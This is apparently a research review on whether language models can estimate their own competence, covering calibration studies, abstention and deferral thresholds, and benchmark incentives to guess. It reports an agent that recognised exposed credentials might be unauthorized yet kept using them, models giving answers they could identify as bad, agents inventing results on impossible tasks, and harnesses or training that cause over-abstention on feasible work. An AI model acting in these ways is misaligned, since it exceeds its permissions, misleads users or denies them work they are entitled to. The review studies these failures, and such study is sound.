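*Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?* (Barkan, Black and Sourbut, 2025) reports three experiments on this question. In the first, the researchers showed Llama, GPT and Claude models 1,140 Python programming tasks and asked for the probability of solving each one in a single attempt. The models then attempted the tasks separately. The prompt warned that predicting success and then failing would be a very serious mistake. The researchers turned off the reasoning that some models do before replying, so that a model couldn't solve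 the task first and then report the result as a prediction.

Every model overestimated how many tasks it would solve, but most were better than chance at distinguishing the tasks they would solve from those they would fail. More capable models were not generally better at making this distinction. In the Claude family, however, overconfidence fell steadily as general capability rose, and the ability to distinguish the tasks seemed to improve. Most Claude models were still worse at this than several Llama and GPT models.

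In the second experiment, a model was offered nine contracts in a row, each for one programming task, and could accept or decline each one. Success on an accepted contract earned $1 and failure cost $1. Half the tasks were solvable, so a model that accepted everything would earn nothing on average, the same as one that declined everything. A model with perfect knowledge of its abilities would accept only the solvable half and earn an average of $0.50 per contract offered. All earlier contracts and results stayed in view, so the models could learn from them. Barkan and colleagues ran 512 of these nine-contract sequences.

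The expected profit per contract is

½ × (share of solvable tasks accepted − share of unsolvable tasks accepted)

Suppose a model accepts 97% of the solvable tasks and 80% of the unsolvable ones, and earns 8.5 cents per contract. If it required a higher probability of success before accepting, it might accept 70% of the solvable tasks and 30% of the unsolvable ones and earn 20 cents per contract, even though it would be no better at telling the two apart.

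By the fifth contract, Claude Sonnet 3.5 was accepting about half of the offers, the same proportion as a perfect predictor, and its profits rose, although its AUROC did not improve. The other Sonnet models and GPT-4.5 also earned much more with experience, again mainly by accepting fewer contracts. GPT-4.1 kept accepting nearly as many contracts as before, and its profit stayed near zero. All the models remained overconfident. Even after failing on about half of the tasks they had accepted or could have accepted, they still predicted success more than half of the time.

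The models' choices nevertheless made sense given their estimates. For each model, Barkan and colleagues looked for a threshold probability above which it accepted and below which it declined, allowing the threshold to vary with the money it had won or lost so far. Such thresholds correctly predicted nearly all decisions. At the threshold, a rational agent is indifferent between accepting and declining, so

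p × u(w + 1) + (1 − p) × u(w − 1) = u(w)

where w is the agent's winnings, u(w) is how much it values them, and p is the threshold. For an agent that cares only about average profit, p is 50%. A threshold of 75% means that losing a dollar counts three times as much as gaining one. All the models were risk-averse in this sense, which explains why a small fall in confidence could lead to a large fall in the number of contracts accepted.

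This is good evidence that bad estimates, rather than erratic choices, cost the models money. It is weaker evidence that the stated probabilities reflect a belief that guides the models' behaviour more generally. The models wrote the probability and then the decision in the same reply, so they could simply have based the decision on the number they had just written. The instructions also told them to decline any contract they were not confident about and to treat past failures as a sign of overconfidence, so some of the apparent risk aversion and learning may be instruction-following.

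The choice of tasks matters even more for the argument about self-models. To make half of the tasks solvable for every model, the researchers drew them from 271 tasks that all the tested models had solved and 193 that all of them had failed, with a small adjustment for two models that came out later. A model could therefore play the game perfectly by estimating task difficulty, without knowing anything about itself. The game left out the other 676 tasks, where the models' results differed and knowledge of one's own particular abilities would have helped.

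### Estimates during and after the work

Barkan and colleagues expected an agent's estimate of its chance of success to improve as it got to know the task. They tested this in their third experiment with SWE-Bench Verified, a set of real software problems that take many steps to fix. Ten models from OpenAI and Anthropic could each use their tools up to 70 times per problem. After every use, the researchers asked the model how likely it was to eventually succeed. They told the models that accurate estimates mattered more than solving the problem.

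All the Claude Sonnet models became more overconfident as they worked. Only GPT-4o, the weakest model in the experiment, became much less overconfident. The Sonnet models' ability to separate successes from failures improved in the early steps, then fell below its starting level. Their confidence rose quickly on problems they went on to solve, but it also rose gradually on problems they went on to fail. Most of the OpenAI models got somewhat better at separating successes from failures. The models that reasoned before acting did no better than the others.

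Kaddour and colleagues tested newer models on 100 problems from SWE-bench Pro, a harder set in which the average fix changes 107 lines of code. They used a fresh copy of the same model as the estimator, so no copy judged its own work. They showed the estimator the work 25%, 50% and 75% of the way through, or gave it the finished code to review.

| Model | Estimate at 25% | Estimate at 50% | Estimate at 75% | Estimate on finished code | Actual success |
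|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 67% | 63% | 47% | 73% | 35% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 87% | 80% | 67% | 77% | 22% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 58% | 37% | 17% | 61% | 27% |

All three systems were far too optimistic about finished code. They were also poor at telling good fixes from bad ones, with AUROCs of 0.58, 0.51 and 0.55. Estimates made before any work, from only the problem and the existing code, separated successes from failures slightly better on average (0.62, 0.53 and 0.64), but with only 100 problems the differences could be due to chance. Gemini's estimates at that stage averaged 99%, so they could barely vary between problems.

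Confidence fell while the work was in progress, unlike that of the Sonnet models in Barkan and colleagues' experiment. It fell about as much for work that succeeded as for work that failed, so the drop was of little use in predicting the outcome. The Claude estimator had become underconfident by the 75% mark, but it was overconfident again on the finished code. The same model can evidently be overconfident or underconfident about the same problems, depending on what it sees and when someone asks.

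The two studies' results may differ partly because of who made the estimates. *Uncertainty Decomposition for Clarification Seeking in LLM Agents* (2026) suggests that an agent that has already committed to an action is inclined to justify it. This would explain why the Sonnet models grew more confident in their own work while a fresh copy grew less confident in someone else's. But it can't fully explain overconfidence, because the fresh copies were overconfident about finished code they had not written. Kaddour and colleagues think that plausible-looking code reassures the reviewer. In one case, an estimator put the chance of success at 45% before the work began, correctly worrying that the agent would not know the exact name of a browser setting. After seeing a coherent but wrong solution, the reviewer put it at 82%.

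Asking the reviewer to look for bugs reduced the expected calibration error from 0.42 to 0.30 for GPT and from 0.37 to 0.24 for Claude. This error is the average gap between stated probability and actual success across bands of estimates. For GPT, the new prompt lowered the estimates by almost the same amount on code that worked and code that failed. A simple statistical correction to the original estimates reduced the error to 0.01 without the new prompt. For Gemini and Claude, the estimates fell more on code that failed than on code that worked, which suggests that searching for bugs turned up new information, though the sample is too small to be sure.

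AI agents' estimates of whether they will succeed at a task seem to become useful mostly near the end of it. *Last Step Matters* (2026) found that halfway through long tasks, agents were on average 77% confident of success, but only 31% of their attempts succeeded. Confidence predicted failure poorly early on and considerably better at the last step, across three different ways of asking for it. A warning at the last step comes after the agent has spent most of the time and money, but it can still stop a bad result from reaching anyone.

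As with single answers, a model's internal states may contain more information about its chances of success than its output does. Mammen, Joswin and Medicherla (2026), in *Do Agents Know When They Succeed?*, predicted success from the hidden states of three small models working on command-line, database and Python tasks. One method tracks how the states change during the task, and the other reads them when the agent chooses an action. Both consistently did better than methods based on the generated text and its probabilities.

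### Tasks that combine skills

A job may also require several skills at once. The hospital's medication review needs pharmacology and arithmetic, and an assistant that roughly knows how well it does at each might still misjudge how well it will do when a task needs both. *MIRROR* (Wang, 2026) tested 16 models' self-predictions on tasks that combine skills. The main test had 112 tasks, covering all 28 pairs of eight domains. Before each task, the model rated from 0 to 100 how confident it was of answering correctly.

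Wang's measure, the Compositional Calibration Error (CCE), is the extra error that appears when a task combines domains:

CCE = (1/n) × Σ ( |p_both − a_both| − |p_one − a_one| )

Here n is the number of tasks, p is predicted accuracy and a is actual accuracy. "Both" refers to the combined task and "one" to the main domain alone. If a model predicts 80% on a combined task and achieves 30%, its error is 0.5. If it predicts 60% in the main domain and achieves 50%, its error is 0.1, so the task adds 0.4 to the sum. A CCE of zero means the model is no worse at predicting combined tasks than single-domain ones.

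The 16 models scored between 0.434 and 0.758, but these scores are hard to interpret. A model with 50% confidence on tasks it passes half the time is perfectly calibrated, yet its confidence is off by 0.5 on each task because it either passes or fails. The subtraction removes this effect only if the single-domain error is also calculated one question at a time. The raw figures are easier to trust. On combined tasks, every model had an average confidence above 73% and an accuracy below 54%.

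Wang concludes that models cannot combine what they know about their separate abilities, but the experiment did not directly test this. The models made each prediction in a new conversation, without their single-domain results, and were not asked to combine anything. A model that had those results and calculated the combined odds might do better. Nearly all the models were open-weight, and none was recent by the end of 2026. The only leading proprietary model was Gemini 2.5 Pro.

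### Models that underestimate themselves

Two studies from late 2026 point towards underconfidence, unlike all the results so far. *LLMs Don't Know What They Know* (Nie, 2026) asked models about 2,226 dated facts, such as past share prices and US Federal Reserve decisions, and whether they knew each answer or were guessing. Most of the frontier models understated their knowledge. GPT-5 got 76% of the facts right but claimed to know only 38%, and it was right about 61% of the facts it said it didn't know, where chance would give about 27%. If these percentages all cover the same facts, almost everything GPT-5 claimed to know was correct. It may have used "I know" only when it was nearly certain, in which case it was being cautious rather than failing to recognize what it knew.

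Variengien (2026), in *LLMs don’t know who they are*, tested how models rate their overall capability on the scale of Epoch AI's *Epoch Capabilities Index*, which combines many benchmarks into one number. GPT-6 Astra scores 166 on this scale and Claude Fable 5.1 scores 164 (Lee, *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*). Variengien found that recent models rated themselves too low. Claude Fable 5.2, Anthropic's strongest public model, and Haiku 5.5, one of its small models, gave themselves similar scores.

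The models then had free access to the web and could write and run code to test their own abilities, but they barely changed their estimates. Most of the change came from working out when their training text ended and inferring that they must have been released after that date. They recognised their model family, such as Claude or ChatGPT, but not their version or size. Variengien calls these quick experimental results, and they deserve less weight than the larger studies until someone repeats them.

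Variengien's proposed explanation is that models build their picture of themselves from outside evidence, mainly text about earlier AI systems, and hardly at all from their own behaviour. Reinforcement learning trains them on millions of very hard tasks, but they seem to keep no record of having solved them. A model trained mostly on descriptions of weaker systems would then underestimate its own abilities.

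Evidence about the names models give themselves fits this well. *who do llms self identify as* reports a test of 190 models on short questions such as "Who are you?". About 60% gave a name other than their official one at least once, although the median model did so in less than 1% of its answers. For a time after ChatGPT's release, almost any model trained as an assistant would say that OpenAI had made it. The answers became more varied as training text described more assistants. Names are an easy case, however, because a model can't learn its name by trial and error, but it could in principle learn that way that it can write a working program.

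*Strangers to Themselves* (2026) gives a more general reason to expect models to describe themselves inaccurately, which is that ordinary training doesn't reward them for doing it accurately. The study also found that different models' rates of agreement with the same statements correlated strongly, while the part of their behaviour specific to each model barely correlated. A model that described a typical language model would therefore be right about much of its own behaviour but wrong where it differs from other models. This is consistent with Fable and Haiku giving themselves similar scores.

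More direct evidence comes from models that also take images as input. *Do Vision-Language Models Know Their Own Visual Weaknesses?* (2026) asked such models to predict their accuracy on different kinds of visual task, such as counting objects. Before training, their predictions were 13 to 16 points too high on average. After training on their own results, the average prediction was within 2 points of their actual accuracy, even for kinds of task left out of the training. So a model's stated level of general ability does depend on the evidence in its training, as Variengien's explanation requires. But training on their own results taught the models no more about which kinds of task were hard for them in particular than training on another model's results did, and a developer could make much the same correction to the average by subtracting 15 points.

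There is a simpler explanation for part of what Variengien found. Text written before the newest models existed can't include their index scores, so a model estimating its own score may be relying on old numbers. It could know exactly which programs it can write and still not know that this ability now corresponds to a score of 164. Testing itself would be of limited help, because it could solve a few problems without learning where they fall on the index. Its belief about the scale would still be out of date, but that need not affect its judgement of any particular task. Researchers could help separate the two explanations by asking models to predict their success on specific tasks and comparing the errors with how far the models underestimate their index scores.

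### Whether the direction of error has changed

These results could be read as a change between generations, with older models overrating themselves and newer ones underrating themselves. Findings about language models go out of date quickly. In *The shelf life of LLM findings*, Queen and Zou (2026) repeated 50 well-known tests on 20 models and found that 44% of the original effects had largely disappeared by September 2026 and another 34% had weakened. The newest models Barkan and colleagues tested were GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, so their results could easily be out of date.

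Newer models are still overconfident on whole tasks. *Blind Spots* (2026) asked models to estimate their chance of completing command-line tasks before they began. GLM-5.2, the best calibrated, overestimated its success by 13 percentage points, and the much smaller Qwen3.5-9B overestimated its own by 38. In *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong* (2026), agents that searched for answers to questions routinely reported 90–100% confidence but were right far less often. GPT-5.6 Sol reported confidence in that range for almost all its answers, while Claude Fable 5's estimates varied more.

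In the most extreme case, *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?* (2026) tested a leading model on open conjectures in geometric analysis, a field that studies shapes with the tools of calculus. On the 87 that passed the study's checks, the model's average estimate of success was 62%, but it solved only 9, or about 10%. Its Brier score of 0.351 was worse than if it had estimated 50% every time. Its estimates still ranked the problems well enough (AUROC 0.714) to help someone decide which to try first. It solved about 5% of the problems to which it gave a probability in the fifties or sixties, 18% of those in the seventies and 3 of the 8 in the eighties. All 87 estimates were at least 50%, so this set of problems could show little underconfidence.

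| Study | What the model estimated | Stated | Actual |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kaddour and colleagues | Gemini 3 Pro's success at fixing software | 77% | 22% |
| *Last Step Matters* | Success, halfway through a long task | 77% | 31% |
| *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?* | Success on open conjectures | 62% | 10% |
| Nie | Share of dated facts GPT-5 knows | 38% | 76% |

The evidence therefore suggests that the studies measure different things. Predicting success on a task requires judging the task as well as oneself. A model can believe that it is an ordinary system from two years ago and also believe that such a system could easily fix the bug in front of it. Kaddour and colleagues found that models were still overconfident when they reviewed code written by a different company's model, which supports this view. The reviewers' overconfidence can be explained by underestimating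 how much can go wrong in a piece of software, but not by a flattering self-image.

Overconfidence also depends on how hard the tasks are. In *Blind Spots*, models lowered their predictions on a harder set of tasks, but by less than their success fell, so overconfidence grew by 2 or 3 points. A model that always predicted 70% would look overconfident on a test it passes 22% of the time and underconfident on one it passes 95% of the time. Researchers tend to choose tests that current models often fail, which makes them more likely to find overconfidence. This can't explain all of the overconfidence, since the models in the contract game were overconfident when exactly half of the tasks were solvable.

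None of these studies gave the same model both kinds of question, so part of the difference may come from a change between model generations. The difference already matters to developers, because telling a model in its instructions that it underestimates its abilities might correct its estimate of its place on the index but could also make it more likely to start work that it will fail to finish.

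## How an estimate of competence decides when to answer, abstain or hand over

Whether a system should answer depends on how much harm a wrong answer would do, as well as on how likely it is to be right. If the hospital's assistant has a 40% chance of getting the baby's dose right, it should withhold the answer, but a nurse stuck on a crossword clue would be glad of an answer with the same chance. Premise 2, that better estimates lead to better abstention and deferral, therefore depends on whether a system takes the potential harm into account and acts accordingly.

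### The threshold rule

Suppose a right answer earns 1 point, a wrong answer loses c points, and abstaining scores 0. If an answer has a probability p of being right, then giving it is worth, on average,

p × 1 − (1 − p) × c = p(1 + c) − c

This is better than abstaining only if

p > c / (1 + c)

If the penalty for an error equals the reward for a right answer, as in the contract game of Barkan and colleagues, the system should answer whenever p is above 50%. If the penalty is three times the reward, the threshold is 75%. For the baby's dose, the hospital might set c at 99, so the system would answer only when p is above 99%.

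Engineers call the choice to withhold an answer the reject option. C. K. Chow analysed it in a 1970 paper on the trade-off between errors and rejections in recognition systems. A 2026 *Nature* article, *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, cites Chow's paper for the classic approach of penalizing errors and shows that rewarding abstention has the same effect. If a correct answer earns 1 point, an error 0 and an abstention 0.75, a system should answer only when its chance of being right is above 75%.

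The three imaginary systems from the discussion of scoring show how the rule works with good and bad estimates. Each has 100 answers, of which 60 have a 90% chance of being right and 40 have a 30% chance. With c = 3, a system that gives all 100 answers gets 66 right and 34 wrong, and scores 66 − 3 × 34 = −36. A system that gives only the 60 answers with a 90% chance gets 54 right and 6 wrong, and scores 54 − 3 × 6 = +36.

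Sorted, whose estimates are 90% and 30%, gives exactly those 60 answers. Flat assigns 66% to every question, which is below the threshold, so it abstains on all 100 and scores 0. Inflated's estimates never fall below 90%, so it answers every question and scores −36.

| Penalty for an error | Answer only above | Flat | Sorted | Inflated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 66 | 66 | 66 |
| 1 | 50% | 32 | 48 | 32 |
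| 3 | 75% | 0 | 36 | −36 |

Calibration protects Flat because a calibrated system that follows the rule can't expect to lose points by answering, whereas Inflated loses 36. But Flat doesn't gain any points, because abstaining selectively also requires discrimination. In the first row, where errors carry no penalty, the three systems score the same, so knowledge of one's limits gives no advantage.

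### Handing a question to someone else

Deferral replaces the zero for abstaining with whatever the helper would achieve. Let q be the helper's chance of being right and k the cost of asking, measured in the same points. Handing over is then worth q(1 + c) − c − k, so the system should prefer its own answer only if

p > q − k / (1 + c)

If neither option is worth more than zero, it should still abstain.

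Suppose c is 3, the pharmacist is right 95% of the time, and each interruption subtracts 0.4 points. Handing a question over is then worth 0.4 points, and the assistant should answer only when its chance of being right is above 85%. Sorted gives its 60 good answers and hands over the other 40, for a total of 52. Flat hands over all 100 and scores 40, so a very accurate helper with a fairly small interruption penalty makes up for most of Flat's lack of self-knowledge. But if the pharmacist is right only 70% of the time on the hardest dosing questions, handing one of those over is worth −0.6 points, and it would be better to leave it unanswered until someone has looked up the dose.

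So even a perfect estimate of p is not enough, because an assistant that knew its own abilities perfectly could still pass the question to a junior doctor who knows less than it does. Most tests of abstention leave out how capable the recipient is. *EARS* (2026), which deals with abstention by sub-agents in large multi-agent systems, points out that benchmarks typically define whether a question is answerable within a fixed task context. Experiments such as the Delegate Game, in which a model either answers a question or passes it to a teammate, come closer to the hospital's problem.

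Developers can also train the choice directly, without separate estimates of p and q, an approach known as learning to defer. The training data include the correct answer and a human helper's answer for each past case. In a common version, "hand over" is one of the answers a classifier can choose. Training rewards the classifier for choosing the correct answer, and also for choosing "hand over" on cases that the helper got right. The classifier learns to hand over the kinds of case that the helper gets right more often than it would.

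Such a system can learn which questions to pass on without describing itself, which counts against the claim that good deferral requires a self-model. However, the trained choice suits one particular helper. If a trainee covers the pharmacist's night shift, the assistant will hand over questions that it would now do better to answer itself. A system with a separate estimate of p would avoid this problem because it would only need a new value for q.

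### Why a model may know its limits and answer anyway

Most tests of language models use the first row of the table. They give 1 point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know", so c is 0 and any guess with some chance of being right beats abstaining. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) argue that this is a major reason why models still make things up, and compare a model to a student taking an exam with no penalty for errors. If two models know the same things, the one that guesses when unsure scores higher than the one that admits it is unsure. Developers use such scores to choose training data and methods, so they end up favoring models that guess.

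Kalai and colleagues checked ten influential benchmarks and found that nine gave no credit for "I don't know". The tenth, WildBench, uses a language model to grade replies to real users on a ten-point scale. Its grading instructions could lead the grader to rate "I don't know" below a fair answer that contains false statements.

Researchers asked DeepSeek-V3 for Kalai's birthday three times and told it to reply only if it knew. It gave three different dates, all wrong. The variation in its answers was a sign that it was guessing, but it still answered instead of abstaining.

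Their *Nature* article adds an experiment that tested a simple filter on four leading models of the time, using 4,326 short factual questions. Each model answered every question twice and judged whether its two answers agreed. If it judged that they didn't, the filter withheld the answer. The last column below gives the penalty for a wrong answer above which the filter is worth having. This threshold is the number of right answers lost divided by the number of wrong answers removed.

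| Model | Right / wrong without filter | Right / wrong with filter | Filter pays if an error costs more than |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 71% / 28% | 61% / 9% | 0.5 |
| GPT-5 | 49% / 44% | 42% / 14% | 0.2 |
| Grok 4 | 49% / 47% | 36% / 15% | 0.4 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 37% / 30% | 34% / 20% | 0.3 |

For GPT-5, the filter prevented 30 wrong answers in every 100 questions but also removed 7 right ones. Almost anyone who relies on the answers would prefer that result, but on a leaderboard that counts only right answers, the model's score drops from 49 to 42. All four models would rank lower for the same reason.

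Kalai and colleagues propose stating the penalty in the question itself, for example by telling the model to answer only if it is more than 75% confident because a wrong answer loses 3 points. When the researchers stated the scoring rule, the models abstained more as the threshold rose. With a 1-point penalty, stating the rule raised Grok 4's average score per question without the filter from 0.02 to 0.22 and GPT-5's from 0.05 to 0.18. These models could evidently identify some of their bad answers but had been giving them anyway. Stating the penalty removes the incentive to guess, but the models were still overconfident. When wrong answers lost 3 or 9 points, all four scored below zero without the filter, so each would have done better to decline every question.

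A comparison of two smaller OpenAI models separates willingness to guess from knowledge. Under ordinary instructions, o4-mini got 20.6% of the questions right and GPT-5-mini got 16.0%, so o4-mini would rank higher on accuracy. But o4-mini got 76.8% wrong and GPT-5-mini only 20.8%, because GPT-5-mini declined nearly two thirds of the questions. When the researchers told both models always to guess, GPT-5-mini scored higher, with 21.8% right against 20.2%. GPT-5-mini had been right on 43% of the questions it chose to answer, but it was right on only about 6 of the roughly 62 extra questions per 100 that it attempted when told to guess, so it tended to abstain on questions it was more likely to get wrong.

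GPT-5-mini also counts against the stronger form of the incentive argument, because OpenAI released it even though it abstained heavily and most leaderboards punished it for that. Developers can resist the pressure created by scoring that rewards guessing. The experiment shows which models such scoring would favor, but it doesn't show how much of today's guessing the scoring caused. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate*, a plain-language account of the research, goes further and calls hallucinations avoidable because models can abstain when uncertain. That is too optimistic about confident errors such as the outdated dose, where the model has little uncertainty to act on.

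The argument still exposes a gap in the case for self-models, because a self-model could supply p but not c, which depends on the nurse, the baby and the hospital. Even a system that knew its limits perfectly would answer every question if it had learned that errors don't matter.

Developers can train models to take c into account. *Training Language Models to Fail Gracefully* (2026) used reinforcement learning in which a sentence in each prompt stated the reward for abstaining, from 0.2 to 0.8 points. Prompting alone is less dependable. *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026) gave models 1,000 four-option questions and told them to answer only if their confidence exceeded a stated percentage. With the threshold at 100%, a model that follows the instruction should never answer. With 7 of 20 wordings of this instruction, Google's Gemma 3 27B failed to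 abstain on more than 80% of the questions.

### How well current models abstain

Artificial Analysis runs a benchmark of factual recall that scores models by the percentage of questions they get right minus the percentage they get wrong, so errors and right answers carry equal weight (c = 1). When the benchmark first appeared, Artificial Analysis (2025) reported that even the best models scored only slightly above zero. In the October 2026 version, *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, Google's Gemini 4 Carbon leads with 54, followed by Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 with 48 and Claude Fable 5.1 with 46. The new version dropped questions that had become too easy, which lowered most models' scores, so models improved more over the year than the increase in scores shows.

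Claude Fable 5.1 has the highest accuracy, 68%, but its net score of 46 implies that it got about 22% of the questions wrong. Gemini 4 Carbon's figures imply that it got about 59% right and only 5% wrong, and declined most of the rest. Which model is better depends on how much harm a wrong answer does.

| Model | Right | Wrong | Score if errors cost 0 | Score if errors cost 1 | Score if errors cost 3 |
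|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 68% | 22% | 68 | 46 | 2 |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 59% | 5% | 59 | 54 | 45 |

The last column assumes that the models would behave as they did on the test, but Fable might well decline more questions if someone told it that each error would lose 3 points. The table therefore shows that the two models have different default thresholds, but not which of them estimates its competence better. Testing that would require comparing them at the same rate of abstention.

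Artificial Analysis also publishes a hallucination rate, which is the share of wrong answers among all the responses that weren't correct, including partial answers and declined questions. Gemini 4 Argon has the lowest, at 4%. The rate can mislead, because a model that declined every question would have a rate of 0%. It can also go up when a model improves. Out of every 100 questions, Fable failed to get 32 right and gave wrong answers to 22 of those, a rate of 69%. If it correctly answered two of the questions it had declined, the rate would be 22 out of 30, or 73%.

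Leaderboards have begun to change in the direction Kalai and colleagues wanted. In version 5 of its main Intelligence Index, Artificial Analysis (2026) gives this benchmark's accuracy 10% of the weight and avoiding hallucination 5%. Although accuracy has twice the weight, each error still counts heavily because the hallucination rate covers only the questions a model fails to get right. If the second component is 100% minus the hallucination rate, a model with Carbon's results gains from a guess only when its chance of being right is above about 58%. Humanity's Last Exam, a very hard general test, was among the nine benchmarks that gave no credit for "I don't know". The multiple-choice version that Artificial Analysis (2026) uses in its separate Decision Index now has an option to decline, and that index also rewards calibrated confidence.

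Other tests use questions that nobody could answer as posed. AbstentionBench, a collection of 20 datasets, includes questions with false premises, questions that leave out necessary information and questions whose answers no one yet knows. *PhantomBench* (2026) reports AbstentionBench's finding that training a model to reason at length made it worse at abstaining. *PhantomBench* also asked models about concepts that don't exist and found that their behavior on these reliably predicted their behavior on rare concepts that do. The baby's dose is one of those rare but existing concepts, so the result gives these artificial questions some relevance to it.

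*The Yes-Man Syndrome* (2026) tested six leading models that could see a robot's surroundings and had to plan how to carry out an instruction. The models abstained 41.3% of the time when the instruction referred to an object that wasn't there, but only 2.6% of the time when it could refer to several objects. Larger models in the GPT-5.4 family did little better than smaller ones, and more reasoning didn't reliably help. The study suggests that more reasoning may lead a model to find a workaround instead of recognizing that it shouldn't act. Some workarounds are harmless, such as picking up one of two identical cups, so a low abstention rate on ambiguous instructions slightly overstates the danger.

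If models answer with a warning instead of abstaining or handing over, most of their errors may still go unmarked. In *Wrong with Confidence* (2026), 75.3% of wrong answers carried no hedge. Hedged answers were wrong 64% of the time and unhedged ones 40.2%, and hedging separated right answers from wrong ones only slightly better than chance, with an AUROC of 0.56. If the hospital sent every hedged answer to the pharmacist, it would catch about a quarter of the errors. When a question left out what it referred to, models that answered usually picked a meaning without saying so. Only 27 of 471 such answers stated the assumption or mentioned the missing information first.

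DeBonis's *Can AI Say "I Don't Know"?* (2026) describes the research interests of Andrea Sikora, a critical-care pharmacist who studies AI at the University of Colorado Anschutz. The article concludes that language models do not express uncertainty by default, though interventions can improve how well they identify it. A hospital that buys an AI assistant should therefore test how well it abstains in the exact setup the nurses will use.

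### Recognizing a limit and acting on it

A system may have a good estimate of its competence and a sensible threshold for stopping, and still continue when it should stop. *Agentic Self-Awareness*, by researchers at the software company Salesforce, cites a case from OpenAI's investigation of a 2026 security incident involving the AI platform Hugging Face. An agent acknowledged that using some exposed credentials might be unauthorized, but the activity continued.

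To measure this gap, the Salesforce researchers took ordinary tasks from two benchmarks, one of command-line work and one of customer service for a shop, and made versions that nobody could properly complete. Some lacked something essential, as when the agent had to recover eleven records but only five had ever existed. Others had conflicting requirements. A third kind, which they called traps, looked fine until the agent started work and found, for example, that an order belonged to a different customer. They kept the original tasks to check whether agents refused needlessly.

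To pass a blocked task, the agent had to identify the blocker, avoid inventing a result, formally abandon the task and give the correct reason. Running on GPT-5.5, it identified the blocker in 54 of 64 blocked command-line tasks (84.4%) but met all the conditions in only 26 (40.6%). The gap reflects more than a failure to act on knowledge, because the agent had to record its decision in a particular file. An agent that stopped and explained the problem in an ordinary message would also fail, even though a nurse would accept that message and would not accept an invented result.

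These tasks test whether a job is possible, which the study distinguishes from whether the agent can do it. No agent could recover six records that never existed, and noticing this takes no self-knowledge. An assistant could pass every such test and still attempt neonatal doses that it gets wrong six times in ten. The questions with false premises and the robot instructions have the same limitation. The results are evidence about control more than about competence limits. Agents would probably do worse at their own limits, because a missing record leaves traces that an agent can find and point to, while a missing skill often doesn't.

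The researchers then tried to close the gap by changing the harness, the software around the model that includes its instructions, checks and stopping rules. A second copy of GPT-5.5 proposed three new versions of the harness in each of eight rounds, and the search kept whichever version scored best. When the score counted only correct handling of blocked tasks, the success rate on the command-line tasks rose from 45.3% in a fresh baseline run to 93.8%. The model itself did not change, so it was already capable of stopping when given a suitable harness.

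However, that figure comes from the same 64 tasks that the search used to select the harness. The shop benchmark is a fairer test because the researchers set aside 32 blocked tasks that the search never used. The selected harness handled 8 of these correctly, the same number as the original. It did worse on 32 feasible shop tasks, where the agent solved 9 (28.1%), compared with 19 (59.4%) with the original harness.

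The agent didn't wrongly abandon any of the 32 feasible tasks, so it hadn't learned to refuse everything. It attempted them but failed more often. The search didn't test harnesses on feasible tasks, so it could choose one that made the agent worse at them. A second search gave equal credit for handling a blocked task correctly and for solving a feasible one. With the resulting harness, the agent still solved 19 feasible tasks and correctly handled 10 blocked ones. With one attempt per task, the difference between 8 and 10 could easily be luck, but the fall from 19 to 9 is less likely to be.

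Over-abstention, declining work the system would have done well, appeared in the command-line tasks. The harness selected for abstention alone wrongly abandoned 4.4% of feasible tasks, compared with 0.7% for the one selected on both criteria. The problem was much worse when Cheang and colleagues trained a model to refuse, since the model also declined many questions it would have answered correctly. A test that contains only blocked tasks can't detect over-abstention, because an agent that abandoned every task would get a perfect score if it also gave the right reasons.

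In the study, the agents also gave separate estimates of how likely each task was to be feasible. On the shop tasks held out from the search, agents using the two selected harnesses were about equally good at telling feasible tasks from blocked ones, with AUROCs of 0.858 and 0.825, and much better than agents using the original harness, at 0.631. But agents using one selected harness solved 28.1% of the feasible tasks, while those using the other solved 59.4%, a difference that a developer who measured only the quality of the estimates would have missed. The agents gave these estimates outside the task itself, so they may not match what guided the work.

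Traps were the hardest tasks, and the agent failed all 11 of those set aside in the shop benchmark with every version of the harness. A neutral request to reconsider helped on the shop tasks, where the agent corrected 57.9% of its wrong judgments about feasibility and abandoned only 2.5% of its right ones. On the command-line tasks, the request never turned a failure to abandon a blocked task into a fully correct response. An assistant reviewing a patient's medication would often discover such a limit only halfway through, when it opens the laboratory results and finds that the crucial one is missing.

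One condition in the study bears directly on premise 4. In it, the harness marked tasks as impossible based on the state of the computer, without any decision by the agent. These verdicts passed the basic check in 53 of the 64 blocked command-line tasks. The study gave no credit for them because it set out to measure the agent's behavior. A hospital would have no reason to care whether the model or the software around it stopped the order, as long as that software let feasible orders through.

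## Whether self-knowledge reduces false reports

Premise 3 is that better estimates of competence lead to fewer false reports. The hospital's assistant could mislead a nurse in three ways. It could state a wrong dose with certainty, which is a false statement about the world. It could claim to have checked a drug reference it never opened, which is a false account of its actions. Or it could claim to know the neonatal guidelines when it doesn't, or deny knowing them when it does, which is a false claim about its knowledge.

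The assistant may do any of these because it lacks the information for a true report. It may also have the information but report something else because training rewarded doing so. Better self-knowledge helps only in the first case, so premise 3 depends on how often missing information is the cause.

### Wrong statements given as certain

An assistant that gives a nurse a dose and says it is 40% sure can still be reporting its confidence accurately if the dose is wrong. Knowing more facts also doesn't guarantee fewer false statements. When OpenAI tested its o3 model in 2025 on questions about people, o3 made more claims than the earlier o1, so it produced more true claims and more false ones.

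Reinforcement learning for reasoning models usually gives 1 point for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, whatever confidence the model states. Like most leaderboards, it therefore rewards guessing. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, changed the reward so that the stated confidence counts. In their method, reinforcement learning with calibration rewards (RLCR), the model writes an answer and then a confidence q between 0 and 1, and receives

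Reward = y − (q − y)²

where y is 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. The subtracted term is the Brier score of a single answer. A right answer stated with 90% confidence earns 0.99, while a wrong answer stated with 90% confidence costs 0.81.

The Brier score is a proper scoring rule, which means that a forecaster gets the best average score by stating the true probability. To see why this carries over to the whole reward, suppose an answer has a probability p of being right. The average reward is

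p − p(1 − q)² − (1 − p)q² = p² − (q − p)²

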